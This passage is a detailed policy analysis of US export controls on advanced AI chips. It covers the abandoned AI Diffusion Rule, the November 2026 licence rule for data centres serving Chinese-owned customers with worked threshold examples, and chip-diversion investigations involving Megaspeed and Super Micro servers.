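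He also objects that the quota would have shrunk as chips improved, from 50,000 H100s to about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. This is less serious than it sounds, because the two sets of chips have the same TPP and the GB300s need less space. But the quota would still have lost value as developers elsewhere built ever larger clusters, because a fixed amount of computing power would have met a shrinking share of what the newest models required.

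For most small states, the strongest objection to the rule was probably uncertainty about future limits. BIS had set allocations only through 2027 and planned to review them every year, while a data centre and its power supply may have to pay for themselves over a decade or more. An investor in Estonia could see that 50,000 H100s was plenty for now but could not know what the limit would be when the first chips needed replacing.

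### Non-enforcement and an abandoned replacement

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department had published two versions, saying in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look into this. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the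 rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

GAO cannot make an agency enforce a rule, so companies kept exporting chips to Poland and Uruguay without licences. But the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that companies had to decide for themselves how much to rely on a press release. The think tank FDD (2026) argued that the announcement had also partly suspended the controls on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but BIS denied this in its guidance that May.

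The replacement took much longer than the department had suggested. Its regulatory agenda promised a "more streamlined framework", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 26 February 2026 a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" went to the White House office that reviews new rules. The news agency Reuters obtained a document describing the plan, and Alper and Nellis reported its main thresholds in March:

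| Size of the order | Condition under discussion |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | A licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer accepted software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US data centres by the buyer's country, or security guarantees |

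The draft would have treated allies and other friendly countries much more alike than the AI Diffusion Rule did. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators to any country, so Norway and Ireland would have lost their exemption. A middle-tier state such as Uruguay might have done better, because the reported thresholds included no fixed national ceiling, though Uruguay's government would have had to give assurances for its 40,000 GB200s.

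Tying the largest orders to investment in the United States would have changed the purpose of the controls. Unlike a government's assurance that it will guard its chips, such investment does not make smuggling harder. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help against diversion, but he thought its worldwide scope suggested that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The Commerce Department replied that it wanted to formalise the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. Small states could seldom offer investment on that scale, though few would have ordered 200,000 chips.

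The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official said the administration was probably divided over how to combine AI dominance with national security, and people who had seen the draft said that it, too, looked burdensome (Freifeld, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, 2026). An administration official called the discussions preliminary (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

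By August the department was working on a narrower plan to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in countries such as Thailand and Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The plan became the rule of 19 November 2026, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security also removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, 18 months after saying it would not enforce it.

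### What survived

The November rule abolished the worldwide licence requirement, and with it the quotas. It also ended the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule:

- the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips
- the licence exception for manufacturing.

The older headquarters test for Chinese-owned buyers also remains.

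Poland, Switzerland and Uruguay are better off without the quotas, because their companies can now buy any number of chips without a licence. The comparison is less clear for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Singaporean company could have bought 1,000 H100s a year without a licence, and BIS would have presumed approval for larger orders until the country reached its quota. The company now needs a licence even for those 1,000, and BIS decides case by case. If it wants 100,000, it no longer faces a fixed limit, but it has no published figure to plan around.

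## Conditions on who may use the chips in a data centre

A licence for 5,000 chips in Malaysia determines where the chips go and who owns them, but until recently US law seldom restricted who could rent them. A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s, even through a subsidiary in Singapore, could rent thousands from a Malaysian company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. A data centre operator may now need a US licence because of who its customers are, even in a country like Uruguay, where it can buy chips without one.

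### When renting was not an export

The gap dated from January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a company that asks how the regulations apply to its business. BIS treated the provider as selling a service because the customer used the machine but never received it. BIS confirmed this view in 2014.

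BIS took a similar view of software, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could let foreign customers run a program on its American server without exporting anything, as long as the customers could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

In 2009 a typical customer might have rented a few servers to run a website. By 2025 a developer in Hangzhou could rent 10,000 H100s in Johor on the same legal basis. It could send its data and code over the internet, train a model for a few months and download the weights. The developer would depend on the data centre's operator, but it would end up with the same model as if it had owned the chips.

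### Approved data centres

BIS first looked closely at data centres' customers when it offered operators a faster way to get chips. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the validated end user programme to data centres on 2 October 2024. The programme lets approved buyers receive chips without a licence for each shipment, and had previously served companies in China and India. The new version covered data centres in other countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

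An operator applying for approval had to describe its owners, its current and expected customers, its physical and computer security, its network and its suppliers, and explain how it would keep forbidden users out. Once approved, it had to send BIS regular reports and let US officials inspect the site. The US government could also ask the host government for assurances. The committee that decides on the Entity List reviewed the applications. It needed a unanimous vote to approve an operator but only a majority to withdraw approval.

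This gave a company in Abu Dhabi a strong reason to choose its tenants carefully, but it had no effect on a company in Johor. Malaysian buyers needed no licence at the time, so they had no reason to apply.

### Warnings about training for Chinese customers

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 added a red flag for companies that rent out computing power. It applied when they helped to train a model with controlled weights for a customer based outside the top tier of allies. Because weights are digital, BIS saw a substantial risk that they would not stay where the customer had trained them. Renting out computing power was still not an export, and BIS never enforced the control on weights.

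On 13 May 2025, the day BIS gave up on that rule, it issued a policy statement about training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries. The statement relied on older controls, which restrict support for weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence to send chips to a data centre that trained models for such purposes. An operator that began such training with chips it already had might also need one, as might any American who helped.

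Whether the warning applied depended on what the model was for. It covered a Malaysian operator that knowingly trained a model for Chinese military intelligence, but probably not one that rented chips to a Chinese developer of shopping assistants. Operators seldom know what a customer will do with a model, and many models have both military and commercial uses. The warning gave cautious companies a reason to ask more questions, but it did not end the trade.

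BIS set stricter conditions on remote users in January 2026, when it relaxed its review policy for some chip sales to China. The buyer must screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones, and the applicant must name any who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is there (Federal Register, 2026). These conditions covered only chips sold under that policy, so they did not apply to a cluster in Johor.

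### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to change the underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, in addition to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS could then regulate the remote rental of chips directly, though it would still have to write the rules.

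The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed the bill again in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending legislation.

The Remote Access Security Act could still matter, because BIS's November 2026 rule covers only data centres abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A landlord in Virginia can therefore keep a Chinese tenant that a landlord in Johor may have to give up. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, although US authorities can inspect a building in Virginia much more easily. The bill could let BIS treat the two landlords alike.

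### The licence requirement of November 2026

The new control is § 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when two conditions hold:

- The chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The person sending or transferring the chips knows this at the time.

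The data centre can be in any foreign country. The control also covers servers that contain the chips, along with related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

The licence is for the chips, so BIS did not have to declare that renting them is an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which fairly describes the rule's effect but not its legal basis.

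A seller that does not know it has a Chinese tenant may not be in violation, unless it ignored obvious signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries or Macau. The control also covers indirect access, so if an operator rents its chips to a cloud company in Dubai, which rents them to a developer in Beijing, the operator has to consider the developer as well.

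The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s but only about 300 GB200s, which fill just over four racks and cost about $25 million at Colossus 2's cost per chip. GB300s score about 60,000 TPP each, so the limit is 200 of them, or less than three racks. If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, the number of chips that fit under it will keep falling as chips improve.

A customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, again at 40% of rated speed. But useful models can take much less computation to train. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. On 760 such chips, that would take about five months. The threshold therefore keeps Chinese customers from training frontier models abroad but still lets them train a model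 like V3, which was impressive two years ago.

TPP measures speed, not the amount of computing done. A customer that rents 400 GB200s for a weekend is therefore above the threshold, while one that rents 250 all year is below it, although the second customer does over a hundred times as much computing.

**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centres together if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

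An operator may need a licence to change who uses its chips, even if the original purchase was lawful. Suppose it buys chips for a local bank and the bank leaves two years later. If the operator then gives them to a Chinese customer and goes over the threshold, it needs a licence. The duty to get one can fall on the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer.

BIS reviews these applications case by case and has not announced a presumption for or against them. An operator might do best with a narrow request, such as 400 GB200s for a Chinese carmaker's crash simulations, with the right to inspect what the customer runs. But BIS has published no decisions showing which customers it accepts.

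The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for each user. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. The exemption could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance, which runs TikTok's recommendations worldwide.

The exemption may also be the hardest part of the rule to police. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model, and an operator does not normally see its customers' code. An operator that relies on the exemption would want a contract that limits what customers run, and some technical means of checking that they comply. The rule is also broader than its stated concern with advanced AI, because other ordinary commercial work has no similar exemption. Country Group D:5 includes countries other than China, so a games company headquartered in Nicaragua could also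 count towards the threshold.

### Which deadlines apply

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with a 90-day grace period only for data centres that were already providing computing power above the threshold before the rule came out. Some press reports gave the impression that the grace period applied more widely. Johnson (2026), for example, wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain the new licences.

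| Situation | What applies |
|---|---|
| A new shipment to a data centre above the threshold | A licence from 19 November 2026 |
| A new shipment to a local firm in one of the five added countries | A licence from 19 November 2026 |
| A shipment already on its way on 19 November | It may be completed by 21 December 2026 if it meets the conditions |
| A data centre that was already above the threshold | A licence by 17 February 2027 if it wants to continue |

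AIAIAI.FYI gives the date as 21 December. The allowance is 30 days, and the thirtieth day falls on a Saturday, which probably explains the extra two days.

A distributor that believed the longer deadline would think it had until February to get the licence. If it sent new servers to a Malaysian company in early December, it would already have broken the rules.

### Two linked sites and three customers

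Suppose a Uruguayan company has 500 GB200s in Montevideo and another 500 in Maldonado, on a shared network that moves work between the two. Each chip scores about 40,000 TPP. The company has three customers:

| Customer | Ultimate parent | Chips in Montevideo | Chips in Maldonado | TPP that counts towards the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank | Uruguay | 200 | 100 | None |
| A software company | Germany | 140 | 280 | None |
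| A games company registered in Luxembourg | China | 160 | 120 | 11.2 million |

The operator needs no licence for this arrangement. The games company then asks for 40 of the bank's chips in Maldonado, which would give it 160 chips, or 6.4 million TPP, at each site. Neither site alone would exceed the threshold, but because the sites are linked, the combined total of 12.8 million would exceed it. The operator would cross the threshold with the 21st extra chip.

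The operator's simplest option is to offer the games company fewer than 20 more chips, which leaves a small margin. It could also apply for a licence and hold back the rest until BIS approves. If the games company only wants to use the chips to recommend games to its players, the exemption may apply, and the operator should keep evidence of that use.

Separating the two sites is riskier. If they no longer shared work or data, each would be well below the threshold. But the games company might connect its own systems across both, and BIS could then argue that the sites were still linked, which would make the separation look like evasion.

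The operator also has to control how its customers share the machines. If its software lets any customer use idle chips, the games company might at times have access to all 1,000 chips, which total 40 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese-owned customer separately or to all of them together. If a second such customer rented 100 GB200s while the games company kept its original 280, each would be below the threshold, but together they would have 15.2 million TPP. BIS refers in its background section to computing power for "an entity", while the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate, refers to "companies", and suggests that companies comment on how the total should be calculated. Until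 BIS clarifies the point, the operator would be wise to count its Chinese-owned customers' computing power together.

Once the operator is over the threshold, it may have trouble buying chips for any customer. Read literally, § 744.24 covers all advanced chips that go into such a data centre, including those for the bank. A tenant with a third of the capacity could delay the whole expansion, which gives sellers a reason to avoid any operator with Chinese customers.

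### Doubts about earlier deployments

In the new rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of data centres that had served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster call these claims "significant but contestable".

BIS might rely on the older headquarters test, which covers chips "for" a company with its headquarters in China. If a Malaysian firm bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 only because a Chinese company had agreed to rent them all, BIS could say the chips were for the Chinese company and had needed a licence from the start. But the 2009 opinion would then offer little protection to any operator that buys chips to fill a particular contract. BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing ones did not go as far.

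BIS's guidance of May 2026 let data centres keep using the chips they had but did not settle the matter. Hogan Lovells (2026) read it as covering even chips that might have arrived without a valid licence, while Greenberg Traurig (2026) took its mention of voluntary self-disclosure as a possible sign of more active enforcement. An operator with a large Chinese tenant could therefore have felt fairly safe in June and learned in November that it had 90 days to get a licence.

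It is also unclear what that licence would be for. If the same tenant keeps using the same chips in the same racks, nobody has exported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. BIS warns that operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", and does not mention fines for the service itself. That threat is enough to deter most operators, because an operator could win the legal argument and still be unable to buy replacement parts or the next generation of chips.

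### What Chinese developers stand to lose

Chinese companies had expected tighter rules. Reuters reported on 12 November that they were trying to secure capacity abroad because a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive might speed up the Remote Access Security Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). One large Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas capacity, and smaller developers were considering South-East Asia. Any contract above the threshold that they signed that week gave them little protection.

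The rule still leaves Chinese developers some access to American chips. They can rent up to the threshold, use data centres in the United States, or rent more if BIS grants the operator's application. They could also rent small amounts from many unrelated operators. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips need to be close together, but it could work well for inference, because each site can answer its own users. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *No Red Flags*, likewise expects that Chinese developers may train models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule would then mainly restrict training, which is what BIS says it wants to limit.

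### Hosts that counted on Chinese tenants

Some data centres in South-East Asia were built for Chinese tenants. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that operators who signed such tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. The American server makers Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that they cannot ship servers already on order. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. SemiAnalysis estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of this disruption may be due to the new licence requirement for five countries, which affects local buyers whoever their tenants are.

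An operator in this position needs new customers quickly. Suppose a Chinese company rents 60% of a data centre's chips, and the operator needs 75% of its full revenue to cover its loan and running costs. When the tenant leaves, revenue drops to 40% and the operator cannot pay its bank. If it rents out all the empty chips again at 7% less, revenue recovers to about 96%. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 had fallen by about that much in a month. The operator can cover its costs at the lower price, but it may run out of money if finding new tenants takes too long.

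Selling the chips is not easy either. Thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers. A Malaysian operator now needs a licence to sell to another local company but not to an American one, which makes American buyers the easier choice. Stan reports that Asian data centres are courting them.

The companies that sell Nvidia's chips have set stricter conditions than BIS. Nvidia had earlier said it would not supply customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Two people told CNBC that sellers were now refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. A seller gains little by checking whether a tenant uses 280 chips or 320, and could lose a lot by getting it wrong. The Uruguayan operator could therefore stay below 12 million TPP and need no licence, but still have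 to stop renting to the games company to get its next delivery.

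## Diversion through third countries: the known cases and their scale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the risk of diversion when it restricted chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Diversion means that a chip sold lawfully, or apparently lawfully, ends up with a user or in a place the rules forbid. Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several diversion cases since early 2025. At least one defendant has pleaded guilty, but the largest case has not gone to trial, and estimates of total diversion are very uncertain.

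### Smuggling chips and renting them out

News reports often mention smuggling and remote access together, because the same companies come under suspicion for both. Until 19 November 2026, US law treated them very differently. Take a company registered in Singapore that bought H100s in 2024 for a data centre in Malaysia:

| What happened | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|
| The company sent the chips on to China without a licence | Illegal |
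| The chips stayed in Malaysia, but the company's real headquarters was in China | The sale to the company needed a licence |
| The chips stayed in Malaysia, the company had no Chinese parent, and it rented them to Chinese customers | Usually legal |

The last row includes "usually" because the older controls on military intelligence and weapons uses still applied, and BIS now questions some purchases made for a particular Chinese tenant.

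Evidence that a developer in Hangzhou is renting a chip in Johor over the internet can weaken a smuggling charge, because it suggests that the chip is still in Johor.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a cloud company based in Singapore, with affiliates in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. In less than three years it became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, according to Crypto News Navigator's account of a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation. US authorities suspect that some of the hardware went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged the company as of 8 December 2026.

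The reported size of Megaspeed's purchases has grown with each investigation. In October 2025 The New York Times put them at about $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. A year later the newspaper reported that one affiliate alone had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). Other press reports put Nvidia's shipments to the company at $7.5 billion. Megaspeed's records list $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware under US export controls, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026).

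These figures cover different companies and periods, and a buyer can cancel a contract before delivery. None of them measures how many chips reached China. But even the lowest figure, $2 billion, would buy 50,000 H100s if each costs about $40,000 with its share of the server. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country the same number under ordinary licences.

Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with the hardware its known data centres appeared to be running, and found the imports were much larger. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so would chips in storage or in data centres the reporters did not know about. Republican senator Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Leaving such expensive hardware idle is odd for a cloud company, but those chips had not gone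 to China when the officials saw them.

According to CryptoRank, the New York Times also reported that Chinese clients appeared to be using chips in Malaysia and Indonesia remotely. That part of the business may well have been legal.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The two departments have confirmed the visit but did not give its results in their statement.

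Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that same month. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The imports do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because most of its chips reach users through server makers and distributors. Some of the chips may also have been ordered before it. Still, the imports suggest that a supplier's blacklist alone cannot keep hardware from a determined buyer.

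Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local company at the FBI's request. They found no AI chips, only server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked (Soeriaatmadja 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The account comes from one anonymous senior Indonesian official, who also alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia. The official said investigators believed that much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. A police general declined to comment when asked about quantities.

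Unused racks are consistent with this account, but also with a data centre that never received its chips. Customs records showing that the chips had entered Indonesia would make the official's claim much stronger. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that most of Megaspeed's operations were in Malaysia. Malaysia has opened its own investigation into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported AI hardware on to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

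Singapore police questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). The investigation of Megaspeed continues. It concerns suspected false declarations in server purchases (Ng, *What is Megaspeed and why are firms like it suspected of smuggling*, 2026). Singapore is looking for breaches of its own laws, so Huang's release does not settle whether anyone broke US export rules.

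US investigators are also trying to find out whether Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, is in practice controlled from China. Cotton says it is a spin-off of 7Road, which he calls a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and that most of its executives were based in China. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, found corporate records that connect the company to past Chinese state investment.

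Past investment is weaker evidence than present control, and neither is quite the same as having a headquarters in China. But the location of Megaspeed's real headquarters could matter more than the missing chips. If it was in China, then on BIS's reading of the law, every H100 Megaspeed bought after the headquarters test took effect in November 2023 needed a licence, even if the chip never left Malaysia. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

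**The US investigation.** After the June 2025 check, the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal case. Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department then paused its own investigation. It did so because the Justice Department asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, cites a New York Times report that the pause came after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. Both accounts could be true, since civil investigators often defer to criminal ones and the order of events does not prove that the lawyer caused the pause.

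Attorney General Todd Blanche has said prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia did receive a subpoena for records around the start of December 2026.

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The listing covers everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial for licence applications. BIS based the rule on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say it had proved any diversion. BIS named several of Megaspeed's affiliates separately, which matters because an unnamed affiliate can still buy while the rule that would extend the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries is suspended.

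One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing.

Megaspeed says it complies with US and local law. In November 2026 it announced an internal investigation of its export practices and said it welcomed appropriate scrutiny, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). It also promised an audit that would account for all of its restricted chips. A complete audit could resolve much of the concern about physical diversion by showing which of the imported chips are still there, but it would reveal less about who controls the company.

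### The indictment over Super Micro servers

On 8 December 2026, federal prosecutors in New York expanded an existing case about servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, bringing the first criminal charges to describe a role for Megaspeed. They accuse three men of sending servers with Nvidia chips to China, including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

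The new defendant is Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. Prosecutors say he used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. According to the Justice Department, one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The other two defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who ran its office in Taiwan. Prosecutors first charged them in March.

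Prosecutors said in the March indictment that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. The orders listed that company as the user, but according to prosecutors, many of the servers went on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Prosecutors also allege that the men deceived inspectors with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines already shipped to China. If that is true, earlier inspections of such sites are weaker evidence that the real servers were still there.

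Some reports, including *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), say that the whole $2.5 billion went to China. The March indictment used that figure for the company's purchases and gave a smaller one for diversion during a specific period. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) mentions more than 1,000 servers. At the price assumed above, 1,000 servers with eight H100s each would cost about $320 million, so the server count and the $2.5 billion probably describe different parts of the case.

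Each man faces three counts of conspiracy, for plotting to break the export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Shao and Chang are fugitives, according to *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China* (Shalev, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

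Nobody from Megaspeed is a defendant either, but the Justice Department now states that Megaspeed "facilitates the diversion of export-controlled technology to China". This is a much stronger claim than the "risk" described in the Entity List rule two weeks earlier. It is still an allegation, and Megaspeed will not have the chance to contest it in court unless prosecutors charge the company.

### The Singapore server investigation

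An earlier case in Singapore also involved Super Micro servers, along with servers from Dell. In February 2025 police and customs officers searched 22 places and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud (Lim, 2025, *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*). The wider investigation covered 22 people and companies suspected of giving false information (VOI, *Singapore Investigate Fraud Related To Nvidia Chip, Allegedly Sent To China*).

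Two of the men, both Singaporeans, ran a local cloud business. Prosecutors say they told server suppliers that the machines would go only to the authorised user. The third, a Chinese national, allegedly told a supplier that a Singapore company would use the servers. The servers were worth about $390 million, enough to buy roughly 10,000 H100s.

Singapore's law and home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to SAYS's *Nvidia AI Chips Allegedly Shipped To Malaysia After Passing Through Singapore*. Local media linked the case to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but the charges do not depend on that link because a false statement to a supplier can be fraud wherever the server ends up.

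The defendants in this case allegedly deceived the suppliers, Dell and Super Micro. In the New York case, by contrast, prosecutors accuse people inside Super Micro of taking part.

In March 2025 a court set bail for the three men at S$600,000 to S$1 million. Malaysia began its own investigation but had not confirmed that any of the servers went on to China, according to IntelliNews' *Singapore’s chip fraud scandal has global repercussions*. In November 2026 Singapore charged another executive, a Chinese national, over purchases of 917 servers. If each server holds eight accelerators, that is about 7,300 chips, though the authorities were not yet certain that all the servers contained them.

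### Other US prosecutions

By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Three of the earlier cases were much smaller than the one in New York, but they better show how varied the sellers are.

In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles. The company had made more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia since October 2022. According to prosecutors, the goods included H100s and powerful gaming cards, and the payments came from Hong Kong and mainland China rather than from the freight companies.

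In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people, two of them American citizens, with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly used a Florida company that called itself a real estate business. Prosecutors say that 400 Nvidia A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. US officials stopped two more orders, one for ten supercomputers with H100s and one for 50 H200s.

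In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a Texas smuggling case. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their recipients. Prosecutors charged two other men in connection with the same network, alleging that one of them had worked with intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence.

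| Case | Chips or servers | Where they were supposed to go | What a court has established |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2026) | Super Micro servers, part of purchases worth $2.5 billion | A company in South-East Asia | Nothing yet; one defendant denies the charges and two are at large |
| Singapore (2025) | Servers worth $390 million | An authorised user in Singapore | Charges of fraud |
| Texas (2025) | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | Customers named in false paperwork | A guilty plea by Hsu and his company |
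| Florida (2025) | 400 A100s, plus orders that officials stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges of export violations |
| California (2025) | H100s and other chips | Singapore and Malaysia | Charges of export violations |

The Texas plea disproved Jensen Huang's claim, made five months earlier in May 2025, that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Huang also pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons, but this point applies better to complete racks than to the individual chips and eight-chip servers in most of these cases.

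Of the five countries that BIS added to its licence requirement in November, all except Brazil appear in at least one of these investigations. The public evidence about Indonesia is mainly one official's account of the Megaspeed search.

### Why Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales misleads

Suspicion of Singapore began with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter ending in October 2024, Nvidia recorded 22% of its revenue in Singapore (about $7.7 billion of $35.1 billion). A city-state of six million people could not have used that many chips, and some commentators concluded that most had gone to China.

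Nvidia's Singapore revenue figure was based on where it sent the bill. *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the company's explanation that "Customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing." Suppose an American cloud company runs its Asian purchasing from Singapore and orders servers for a site in Japan. The servers ship directly from a Taiwanese factory to Japan, but the sale counts as Singaporean revenue.

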